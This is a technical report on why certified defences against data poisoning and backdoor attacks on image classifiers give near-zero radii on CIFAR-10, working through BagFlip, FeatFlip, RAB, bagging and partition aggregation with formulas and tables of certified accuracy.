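# Why certified radii against backdoor poisoning shrink to near zero on CIFAR-10

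## Poisoning with and without a trigger, and what a certified radius says

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of a machine-learning model's training set to change what the trained model predicts. For instance, an attacker might post images that a company later scrapes from the web. For each prediction, a certified defence computes a number called the certified radius and proves that no attacker who corrupts at most that many training examples can change the prediction.

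Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) introduced a defence of this kind, *BagFlip*, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They report that the certified radius is "almost zero" when the attacker can also alter the photograph being classified. When the attacker can alter only the training images, the same method certifies CIFAR-10 predictions against a modest number of corrupted images.

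Researchers want proofs against backdoor attacks because defences tested only by experiment have a poor record. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Neural Cleanse, which tries to detect and reconstruct a planted pattern. Other researchers soon showed that it misses patterns of a different size, shape or position. Such defences stop the attacks their designers tried and perhaps some others, whereas a certificate covers every change within its radius, so no new attack can overturn it. However, the 'radius that can be proved may be very small, or there may be none.

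### Three attacks on one photograph

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into trucks, birds and several other classes, and an attacker wants it to label a particular truck as a bird.

In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training set. They might add a few hundred pictures of similar trucks with the label "bird", but they don't alter the photograph of the target truck. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training set unchanged and, after training, changes some pixels of the truck photograph until the model misclassifies it.

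A backdoor attack uses both kinds of access. The attacker pastes a small yellow square into the corner of some training photographs and labels all of them "bird", and the model learns to associate the square with birds. Later the attacker puts the same square, the trigger, on the photograph of the truck. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, cite earlier work in which a trigger of one or four pixels was enough. *RAB* also notes that a backdoored model usually performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs, so checking its accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a malware version, in which the attacker adds a particular line of code to harmless programs in the training set and later adds the same line to malware to hide it from the model.

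*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead divides poisoning into untargeted attacks, which lower a model's overall performance; targeted attacks on specific inputs; and backdoor attacks. In this report, untargeted and targeted attacks both count as trigger-less as long as the attacker doesn't change the test input.

A backdoor attack poisons the training data and adds a trigger to the test image, and each change can be harmless without the other. If the trigger is a yellow square, a model trained on clean photographs ignores it, and a poisoned model still recognises a truck without the square. The poisoned model fails only when the square is present. Combining a defence against poisoned training data with a defence against altered test images therefore doesn't automatically protect against backdoors. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni,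 2023), a defence that the same group published after BagFlip, used known backdoor attacks to break certified defences of both kinds.

### The guarantees as formulas

Write A(D, x) for the label that a training procedure A gives to the input x after training on the dataset D. Let S(D, r) be the set of all datasets that an attacker can produce by changing at most r examples of D, and let π(x, s) be the set of all inputs that differ from x in at most s features. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The guarantees are then:

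- Trigger-less: A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r).
- Evasion: A(D, x′) = A(D, x) for every x′ in π(x, s).
- Backdoor: A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r) and every x′ in π(x, s).

An attacker may change nothing, so π(x, s) contains x and S(D, r) contains D. Setting x′ = x in the backdoor formula gives the trigger-less formula, and setting D′ = D gives the evasion formula. A backdoor guarantee therefore implies the other two. This means that a prediction's backdoor radius, measured in training examples, is at most its trigger-less radius. The trigger size that the guarantee covers, measured in features, is at most the number of features that can be changed without changing the prediction when the training data are clean.

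The second limit is harsher. If changing a single feature of the truck photograph flips the prediction of a cleanly trained model, then no backdoor guarantee exists for one-feature triggers, however few training examples the attacker may change. PECAN makes the same point by setting r = 0, which reduces the backdoor formula to plain evasion robustness. It also distinguishes two results that are often both called "a radius of zero". A radius of 0 means that the prediction provably withstands the trigger but not the trigger plus any poisoning. If PECAN cannot prove robustness even to the trigger alone, it returns a separate symbol for "no certificate".

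This ordering holds for one fixed training procedure, so applying it to published numbers takes some care. BagFlip adds random noise to the test image when it certifies against backdoors but not when it certifies against trigger-less attacks. Its two sets of results therefore come from slightly different procedures, and part of the gap between them is accuracy lost to the extra noise.

Papers also define backdoor robustness differently. Weber and colleagues guarantee that a test image containing the trigger gets the same prediction after poisoned training as after clean training. This guarantee can hold even if a cleanly trained model mistakes the marked truck for a bird, so it doesn't imply evasion robustness and the argument above doesn't apply to it. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that several earlier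 definitions of backdoor robustness don't cover joint changes to training and test data. Its own definition has two separate radii, one for the training set and one for the test input.

The papers also measure the radius in different units. BagFlip counts a modified training example as one change. PECAN also lets the attacker insert and delete examples, and counts a modification as one deletion plus one insertion, so a radius of 2 in PECAN covers a single modified image. BagFlip also limits how far the attacker may alter each example. This limit, the trigger size s, applies to both the poisoned training examples and the test input. With s = 1 the attacker may change one feature per example, and with s = ∞ they may rewrite the examples completely.

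### Certified accuracy and the four datasets

A certified radius applies to a single prediction. To evaluate a whole method, researchers report certified accuracy at R, which is the share of test inputs that the method classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. Certified accuracy cannot rise as R grows. For BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues express R as a percentage of the training set, called the poisoning amount.

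Certified accuracy at R = 0 means something different for the two kinds of poisoning. In a trigger-less attack, the attacker can change nothing at R = 0, so certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A backdoor attacker can still alter the test input, so certified accuracy is the share of inputs with a proven defence against evasion. The curve for backdoor attacks can therefore start far below the method's ordinary accuracy, or at zero.

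The certificate does not show whether a prediction is right. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Certified accuracy accounts for correctness by comparing the predictions with the known labels of the test set.

BagFlip's main experiments use four datasets:

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 features.
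- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 features.
- EMBER is a malware-detection dataset with 600,000 training and 200,000 test programs, each described by 2,351 features.
- Contagio, also for malware detection, has 135 features per example, and Zhang and colleagues split it into 6,000 training and 4,000 test examples.

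One percent of the training set is 600 images on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. A one-feature trigger on CIFAR-10 is smaller than a one-pixel trigger because each pixel has three colour values. Before training, Zhang and colleagues coarsen the data to four possible values per feature on CIFAR-10 and two on the other three datasets. BagFlip gives usable backdoor certificates on MNIST and Contagio, the two datasets with the fewest features, but fails on EMBER and CIFAR-10.

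### Smoothing a whole training run

There are too many possible poisoned datasets to check the formulas above by trying each one. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10³⁰ for 1,000 training examples and r = 10. The certificates rely instead on randomized smoothing, which began as a defence against evasion attacks.

In the original form of randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of a test image, adds random noise to each, runs them all through one trained classifier and returns the most frequent answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the sharpest version of this method. A small change to the image by an attacker hardly affects the vote, because the noise is far larger than the change. Almost any noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered image, and vice versa, with a slightly different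 probability.

The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, inferred from this that the smoothed function can be an entire learning procedure, which takes a training set and a test input, trains a model and outputs a label. Adding noise to the training set then gives a guarantee against changes to it. They worked this out for an attacker who flips training labels. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors by adding noise to the training features, the training labels and the test image together.

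In practice, the defender randomly perturbs the training set, trains a model on the result, and uses that model to classify a randomly perturbed version of the test image. The defender does this N times, and the most common label is the smoothed procedure's prediction. BagFlip perturbs the data by picking a random sample of the training examples and randomly changing some of their features, along with some features of the test image, to other values.

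The certificate depends on one measured quantity, the vote share p*, which is the probability that a randomly perturbed run returns the winning label. Protection is small when the winning label leads narrowly and grows as p* rises. The size of this gain depends on how strongly the attacker's changes can shift the probabilities of the random runs.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

An outcome is one complete random draw of a perturbed training set and a perturbed test image. The defender can calculate the probability of every outcome, both for clean data and for any poisoned version. The defender can also measure the vote share p* with clean data, but doesn't know which outcomes lead to the winning label, because finding out would require training a model for each of an astronomical number of outcomes.

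The proof therefore uses the worst case among all procedures that return the winning label with probability p* on clean data, namely the one that returns it least often on poisoned data. If even that procedure returns the winning label more than half the time on poisoned data, so does the real one, and the prediction is certified. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the worst procedure. The procedure sorts outcomes by how much more likely they are with clean data than with poisoned data, and assigns the winning label from the top of that order until the total probability with clean data reaches p*. These outcomes count fully toward the vote on clean data but become rare after poisoning. Zhang and colleagues compare the task to filling a knapsack of volume p* at the lowest total cost, where an item's volume is its probability with clean data and its cost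 is its probability with poisoned data.

They illustrate the argument with four outcomes and a vote share of 0.95:

| Outcome | Probability, clean data | Probability, poisoned data | Ratio | Worst procedure returns the winning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₃ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | always |
| o₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | always |
| o₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | always |
| o₄ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | half of the time |

The first three outcomes account for 0.9 of the 0.95. The remaining 0.05 has to come from o₄ and is half of that outcome's clean probability of 0.1. On poisoned data, o₃ contributes 0.1, o₁ and o₂ together contribute 0.5, and half of o₄'s 0.4 contributes 0.2, for a total of 0.8. So a label that wins 95% of the votes on clean data keeps at least 80% on poisoned data, regardless of the models' internals, and the certificate holds.

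In the same table, the guarantee weakens quickly as the vote share falls. The lower bound drops fastest as the vote share goes from 1 to 0.9, where each percentage point of disagreement on clean data lowers the bound on poisoned data by four points, because poisoning makes o₄ four times as likely. At a vote share of 0.9, the worst procedure never returns the winning label on o₄, and the bound is 0.6. At 0.8 the bound is exactly 0.5, so there is no certificate, although four out of five runs still agree. Stronger poisoning produces outcomes with more extreme ratios, so the vote share needed for a certificate moves towards 1.

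The same reasoning applies with more than two classes, except that the lower bound for the winning label has to exceed an upper bound for the runner-up instead of one half.

For Gaussian noise on a test image, Cohen and colleagues used the lemma to show that the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and that in the two-class case the certified radius equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p*). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. They also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any change larger than this radius, some classifier with the same vote shares switches its answer. The classifier in use may be nothing like that one, but the certificate must cover both because the vote shares don't distinguish them.

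### How many votes a finite number of models can prove

The vote share p* isn't known exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by training N models and counting their votes. The proof then replaces p* with the Clopper–Pearson bound, a lower bound that holds with high probability. If n of the N models vote for the winning label and the defender accepts an error rate of α, the bound is the value of p at which n or more models would vote for that label with probability exactly α. If the true vote share were any lower, that probability would be less than α.

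Agreement among all N models is the best possible case. If each model returns the winning label with probability p, all of them do so with probability pᴺ. Setting pᴺ = α and solving for p gives

vote ceiling = α^(1/N).

A certificate cannot start from a vote share above this ceiling, even if the models would never disagree. BagFlip uses N = 1,000 models and a confidence level of 0.999, so α = 0.001 and the ceiling for a single estimate is 0.001^(1/1,000) = 0.9931.

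BagFlip's actual ceiling is lower. Training 1,000 new models for every test image would take far too much compute, so Zhang and colleagues train 1,000 models once and reuse them for the whole test set. To keep the risk that any estimate is wrong at 0.001, they divide that error rate evenly among the test images (the Bonferroni correction) and again among the classes. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each estimate gets an error rate of 0.001 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁸, and the ceiling becomes (10⁻⁸)^(1/1,000) = 0.9817. If one of the 1,000 models predicts a different class, the bound drops to 0.9787.

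The figures in this table, like those just given, are calculated from the settings in the papers. The third row is a hypothetical case with ten times as many models.

| Setting | Models or samples | Error rate per estimate | Vote ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagFlip, one estimate | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.9931 |
| BagFlip, 10,000 test images and 10 classes | 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9817 |
| The same with more models | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.9982 |
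| Cohen and colleagues, evasion only | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.99993 |

The last row shows why the ceiling limits poisoning certificates more than evasion certificates. Each extra vote against evasion requires only another pass of a noisy image through a finished network, while each extra vote against poisoning requires training another model. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image against evasion with 100,000 votes. For poisoning, Rosenfeld called training a new classifier for each of thousands of samples "wildly intractable", and he and his colleagues avoided it by using a linear classifier whose votes they could bound with a formula. Zhang and colleagues trained their thousand networks, which took about 16 hours for MNIST on a single graphics processor. At that rate, the 10,000 models in the third row would take close to a week.

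Cohen and colleagues point out that the number of votes limits the certified radius even when the true radius is infinite, as it is for a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Under Gaussian noise at α = 0.001, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 2.46σ, and 100,000 certify 3.81σ. In Cohen and colleagues' plots, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the largest radius that unanimous votes can certify.

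BagFlip's ceiling of 0.9817 always leaves 0.0183 of the probability unaccounted for, and in the worst case all of it falls on outcomes that poisoning makes more likely. If poisoning makes those outcomes 28 times as likely, 0.0183 grows to 0.51. The proof can then no longer guarantee the winning label a majority, even though all thousand models voted for it.

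## CIFAR-10 without a trigger: what bagging and partitioning certify

Certificates on CIFAR-10 work when the attacker changes only the training set, although the radii are small. Two methods from 2020 prove that many predictions survive a handful of corrupted images among the 50,000, and later methods have raised that number. Both train many models on small portions of the training set, so a corrupted image affects only a few of them. Because the backdoor radius falls to about zero on the same dataset, these results serve as a control, showing how much robustness is lost on CIFAR-10 before a trigger is added to the test image.

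### Bagging: many small random samples

Statisticians have used bagging since the 1990s to make predictions more accurate. The defender draws N random samples, or bags, of k training examples each and trains a model on each bag. The examples are drawn with replacement, so the same image can appear twice in one bag. The N models then vote on the label. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved how much poisoning the vote withstands, whatever learning algorithm the defender uses.

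Suppose the attacker replaces r of the n training images. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so a bag of k draws misses them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. Poisoning doesn't affect these bags. They are as likely as before, and the models trained on them vote as before. For the remaining bags the proof assumes the worst: every bag with one of the original images had voted for the winning label, and every bag with a replacement votes against it. The winner's vote share then falls from p* to

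p* − [1 − (1 − r/n)^k].

With two classes, the prediction survives if this is still more than one half. Solving for r/n gives

r/n < 1 − (1.5 − p*)^(1/k).

The share of bags that contain a corrupted image has to stay below p* − 0.5. With ten classes, this condition is cautious because it assumes that all the votes against the winner go to a single rival. Jia and colleagues' theorem uses the actual gap between the winner and the runner-up. They also showed that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares without assumptions about the learning algorithm. In their experiments, an attacker who could also insert and delete images did no better than one who could only modify them.

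The table applies the two-class formula to the bag sizes researchers have used, so its values are calculations, not published results. The third column uses the vote ceiling of 0.9817, the highest vote share that can be proven across the whole test set when all 1,000 models agree.

| Dataset and bag size | Bags that one corrupted image reaches | Radius if all models agree | Radius at p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
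| MNIST, k = 100 | 0.17% | 393 images | 63 images |
| CIFAR-10, k = 1,000 | 1.98% | 32 images | 5 images |
| CIFAR-10, k = 500 | 1.00% | 65 images | 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, k = 100 | 0.20% | 327 images | 52 images |

Zhang and colleagues used the bag sizes in the first two rows when they compared Bagging with BagFlip. On MNIST, Bagging's certified accuracy dropped to zero just after 393 images, or 0.66% of the training set. Their plots for trigger-less attacks on CIFAR-10 extend only to between 35 and 40 images, which fits the calculated limit of 32.

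The limited number of models has little to do with the drop from 393 to 32. If the defender somehow knew that p* was exactly 1, the CIFAR-10 radius would rise from 32 to 34 images. Training ten thousand models instead of one thousand would therefore gain the defender two images at most on a unanimous prediction. Bag size matters far more. For small amounts of poisoning the formula is close to

r ≈ (n/k) · ln(1 / (1.5 − p*)),

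so the radius grows in proportion to n/k, the size of the training set measured in bags. MNIST holds 600 bags' worth of data at k = 100, and CIFAR-10 holds 50 at k = 1,000.

Disagreement among the models also lowers the radius, but gradually. At p* = 0.6, with all the other votes going to one class, the CIFAR-10 certificate still covers five images. If the runner-up has only 0.2 and the remaining votes are scattered, it covers eleven.

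### Partitioning: one model for each corrupted image

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) removed the randomness. The method, DPA, divides the training set into m partitions that don't overlap and trains one model on each. It assigns each image to a partition by the sum of its pixel values modulo m. This depends only on the image itself, so the attacker cannot move other images to different partitions. DPA also sorts the images before training and fixes the random seeds, so an untouched partition always produces the same model.

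Inserting or deleting one image changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The certified radius is therefore half the vote gap, rounded down:

radius = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the winner and for its closest rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 36 of 50 models vote "truck" and 8 vote "bird". The gap is 28, but DPA gives a tie to the class that comes first in the dataset's numbering, which here is "bird". So t is 1, and the prediction survives any 13 insertions or deletions. As in PECAN, a modified image counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in another partition. The same prediction therefore survives six modified images.

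DPA needs no confidence level and has no vote ceiling, since the defender counts all the votes there are. Its radius can never exceed m/2, however, so a large radius requires many partitions. Levine and Feizi report the median radius, the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%:

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
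|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The last row has no median radius because the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even with clean data.

### Why CIFAR-10 needs larger portions

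A model trained on fifty handwritten MNIST digits classifies 77% of new digits correctly. With CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy is 23% after training on fifty images and 56% after training on a thousand. The defender therefore has to give each CIFAR-10 model a larger share of the training set, so each corrupted image reaches a larger share of the models. In DPA, one image can affect 2% of the votes with 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, but less than 0.1% with 1,200 partitions on MNIST.

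The amount of training data, rather than computing power, keeps the number of partitions low. At the training times that Levine and Feizi report, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor and 1,000 take about five hours. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) reduced training time by making each network narrower as they added partitions. On a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small photographs, they trained 16 narrower networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide network on all the data. They also found that dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples one model needs gives a practical estimate of how many models a defender can use before accuracy suffers. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that defences of this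 kind may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

Levine and Feizi also tested an attacker who can change labels but not images, and the result supports this explanation. Against such an attacker the defender can trust the unlabelled images, so all the models can share a feature extractor trained on the full 50,000. Each model then needs only a few labels. With 1,000 partitions and images of the same size as before, a single model reaches 76% accuracy, the vote reaches 89%, and the median radius is 392 flipped labels. Part of the gain comes from the weaker attacker, but without the shared features a vote among 1,000 models was wrong more than half the time.

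Outside data helps for the same reason. Jia and colleagues extracted features from CIFAR-10 images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, reduced the bag size from 500 to 100, and obtained much higher certified accuracy. By the formula, the smaller bag size raises the radius of a unanimous prediction from 65 images to 327. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that ImageNet pretraining also helps partitioned models that output a set of possible labels instead of one, making the sets considerably smaller. The guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned the pretraining data.

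### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Both radii grow with the number of models that the training set has enough data to train separately. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that every defence faces the same limit. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n₀ clean examples to classify a particular test input correctly. According to the conjecture, no defence that trains on n examples can tolerate more than n/n₀ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples.

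They proved it for several artificial problems. In the simplest, there are M possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise. To label a given input, it must have seen that input, which takes on the order of M random examples. But a training set of n examples contains only about n/M copies of the input, and an attacker who corrupts those copies leaves the learner with no reliable information about its label. The same relation holds when each class forms a bell-shaped cluster of points. The closer together the clusters are, the more examples the learner needs and the fewer the attacker has to change.

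A more general argument explains why the two numbers move together. Suppose two data distributions give the test input different correct labels, and let δ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing, on average, a share δ of the training set. When δ is small, the learner therefore needs many examples, and the attacker has to change only a small share of them.

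If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from data as efficiently as possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested whether more data-efficient models improve DPA on CIFAR-10. They replaced the original training recipe with AutoAugment, a stronger set of random image distortions, and the models reached the same accuracy with half as much data. DPA could then use about twice as many partitions and tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images at similar certified accuracy.

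They also examined an apparent counterexample, a certified defence based on nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. It had tolerated far more poisoning than DPA on CIFAR-10, though at low accuracy. When they used a nearest-neighbour rule as the learner inside DPA, DPA became about as robust, so the advantage had come from the learner, as the conjecture predicts.

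The conjecture has been proved only for special cases. Because n₀ for CIFAR-10 and the constant factor are both unknown, it predicts how the radius scales but not the radius itself. It also concerns a single chosen test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that limits of this kind can overstate the danger from an attacker who only inserts examples and wants to lower overall accuracy. That objection has less force for the certificates compared here, because they protect one prediction at a time.

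### Published results on CIFAR-10

Most improvements to DPA keep the partitions and make better use of the votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into m·d small parts and uses each part to train d of m·d models. Each model still trains on 1/m of the data, and each image still reaches 1/m of the models, but the defender now knows which d models a given part can influence. If some of them already vote for the rival, an attacker gains nothing by corrupting them, and the proof can take this into account. The method requires d times as much training.

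In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) add a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In DPA, a model that votes for a third class adds nothing to the gap between the leaders. In the second round, it votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, which usually widens the gap. On CIFAR-10, this raises DPA's certified accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points without extra training. They also tried a boosted version of DPA, which trains d models with different random seeds on each partition and averages their scores.

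The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by attack size, measured as the number of insertions and deletions. A total of 20 corresponds to ten modified images, or 0.02% of the training set.

| Method | Partitions (m) | Models trained | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| DPA | 250 | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Finite Aggregation | 50 | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
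| Finite Aggregation | 250 | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 250 | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 50 | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 50 | 1,600 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The last row has the highest figures, but they look odd. Going from 16 to 32 models per partition raises certified accuracy at 20 changes by 20 points, although averaging over more random seeds should bring diminishing returns. The same step adds 0.4 points on a dataset of traffic signs, and going from 8 to 16 models per partition adds 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions. The 40.7% from Finite Aggregation with a run-off is therefore the safer estimate of what these methods achieve at 20 changes.

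How DPA compares with Bagging depends on how changes to the training set are counted. The Finite Aggregation paper puts DPA ahead on CIFAR-10. At 10 poisoned images, DPA certifies more than 46%, and Bagging and its variants certify less than 40%. At 20, the figures are about 34% and less than 25%. This comparison is fair if the attacker only inserts images. If the attacker modifies them, ten modified images count as 20 changes for DPA, so its 34% should be compared with Bagging's "less than 40%", and DPA's lead may disappear.

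All these figures somewhat understate the accuracy guaranteed over the whole test set, because they are calculated as if the attacker could prepare a different poisoned training set for each test image. Wang, Levine and Feizi also calculated the accuracy that DPA guarantees against a single insertion or deletion when the attacker must use the same poisoned training set for every test image. With 50 partitions, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.8%.

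In April 2026, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still described partitioning as the state of the art against general poisoning, citing methods from 2020 to 2023. Their own advance concerns flipped labels. The standard proof assumes that a single flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use a mathematical description of very wide neural networks to calculate how many flips each model can withstand, and then find the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten partitions certified up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than the standard assumption did with 1,000. Each of the ten models has a hundred times as many labels as each of the 1,000 weaker ones, and the new proof takes into account how many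 flips it can withstand.

Other recent work, including *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, certifies a single training run without a vote. The second paper gives exact answers for unmodified training. These methods are hard to scale. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, existing bounds on gradient-based training become too loose to prove anything after a few iterations, especially with many classes. They add that an earlier exact method for label flips, based on mixed-integer programming, could handle only a few hundred training examples, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

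## The first backdoor certificates: noise on every training image

The proofs for bagging and partitioning don't cover triggers, because they rely on each corrupted training image reaching only a few of the models, and a trigger in the test image reaches all of them. For the first two certificates against backdoor attacks, both from early 2020, the defender therefore adds random noise to every training image and trains each model on the complete set. Both certificates are mathematically sound, but they hold only for very small amounts of poisoning.

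### FeatFlip: the whole problem as one list of numbers

Wang and colleagues join the training images, their labels and the test image into one long list. Any attack, in training or afterwards, changes some entries of this list. In each run of the smoothed procedure, the defender keeps each entry with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces it with another possible value. Zhang and colleagues later called the method FeatFlip.

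Because the list includes the test image, the certificate satisfies the full backdoor formula. The radius is the total number of changed entries the certificate tolerates, so an attacker with a budget of two may change any two, such as two labels, two pixels of one training image, or one training pixel and one pixel of the test image.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment using only the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. They made every pixel either black or white and drew 100 images for training and 1,000 for testing. They then trained 10,000 two-layer neural networks on noisy versions of the 100 training images. On average, the noise flipped 78 of the 784 pixels in each image and 10 of the 100 training labels. Certified accuracy was 36% at two changes.

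Two changes are not enough for an ordinary backdoor, because even the smallest one that relabels an image needs three: a pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image. An attacker who leaves the label alone needs only two, so the 36% covers the smallest backdoor of that kind. But most attackers poison more than one image, and a one-pixel trigger with a changed label on ten training images takes 21 changes.

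### Why 10,000 models cannot certify a third change

The knapsack argument gives the vote share that three changes require. Pixels and labels both have two possible values here, so each attacked entry keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. After the noise, clean and poisoned data can be distinguished only by how many of the three attacked entries show their original value. The chance that none of them does is 0.1³ = 0.001 with clean data and 0.9³ = 0.729 with poisoned data. The second chance is higher because the attacker has already flipped all three entries, so none shows its original value if the noise leaves them unchanged.

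The worst procedure therefore returns the winning label on every other outcome first. Those outcomes make up 0.999 of the probability with clean data but only 0.271 with poisoned data. To get past one half, the winning label needs another 0.229 from the last outcome, which is 729 times as likely after poisoning. The required vote share is

0.999 + 0.229 / 729 = 0.999314.

With 10,000 unanimous models and an error rate of 0.001, the vote ceiling is 0.999309, just short of this. It drops to 0.99862 if the defender divides the error rate among the 1,000 test images, as Wang and colleagues describe. So even if all the models had agreed, FeatFlip could not have certified a third change for any test image at this noise level.

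The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of changes, with the error rate divided among 1,000 test images.

| Changed pixels and labels in total | Vote share required | Unanimous models required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9444 | about 240 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | about 2,200 |
| 3 | 0.99931 | about 20,100 |
| 4 | 0.999924 | about 181,000 |

Each further change requires about nine times as many models, because it makes the least favourable outcome nine times as likely relative to clean data. If the defender added more noise, keeping each entry with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, three changes would need a vote share of only 0.9922, but the models would have to learn from digits with a fifth of their pixels flipped and a fifth of their labels wrong.

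The figure is only 36% because certifying two changes requires more than 99.6% of the 10,000 models to agree, and on most test images fewer did. Zhang and colleagues give FeatFlip's ordinary accuracy as 98%, so the models weren't poor.

### From 100 images to 60,000

Zhang and colleagues estimate that FeatFlip would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory to compute its certificates for the full MNIST training set. Its algorithm builds a table that grows with the size of the training set, so Wang and colleagues limited their test to 100 images.

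This obstacle comes more from the algorithm than from the guarantee. Entries the attacker doesn't change are equally likely to flip with clean and with poisoned data, so they cancel out of the ratio. The calculation above doesn't use the number of training images, so for black-and-white pixels it would give the same thresholds with 60,000 images. A better algorithm could use less memory, but certifying a prediction against changes to two of full MNIST's 47 million entries would still require a vote share of 0.9938.

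Comparing FeatFlip with later methods requires care for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues' comparison table lists the 36% at a poisoning amount of 0 and zeros at 0.5% and 1%. They assume an attacker who can change one pixel or the label of each poisoned image, plus one pixel of the test image. Poisoning one image then takes two changes in total, which FeatFlip certifies for 36% of test images, and one image is already 1% of FeatFlip's training set. The zeros hold for all 13,007 images of ones and sevens in the MNIST training set, where 1% is 130 images.

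### RAB: Gaussian noise and the square root of r

Weber and colleagues' method, RAB, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of every training image, trains a model on the result and repeats this N times. They measure the size of a trigger δ by its Euclidean norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, instead of by the number of pixels it changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1. Turning a colour pixel from black to white changes three values and gives a norm of 1.73.

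Suppose the attacker adds the same trigger to r training images. Let pA be the lower bound on the winning label's vote share and pB the upper bound on the runner-up's. The prediction is certified if

‖δ‖ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2√r).

With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the right-hand side becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(pA)/√r. This is Cohen and colleagues' radius for evasion attacks divided by √r.

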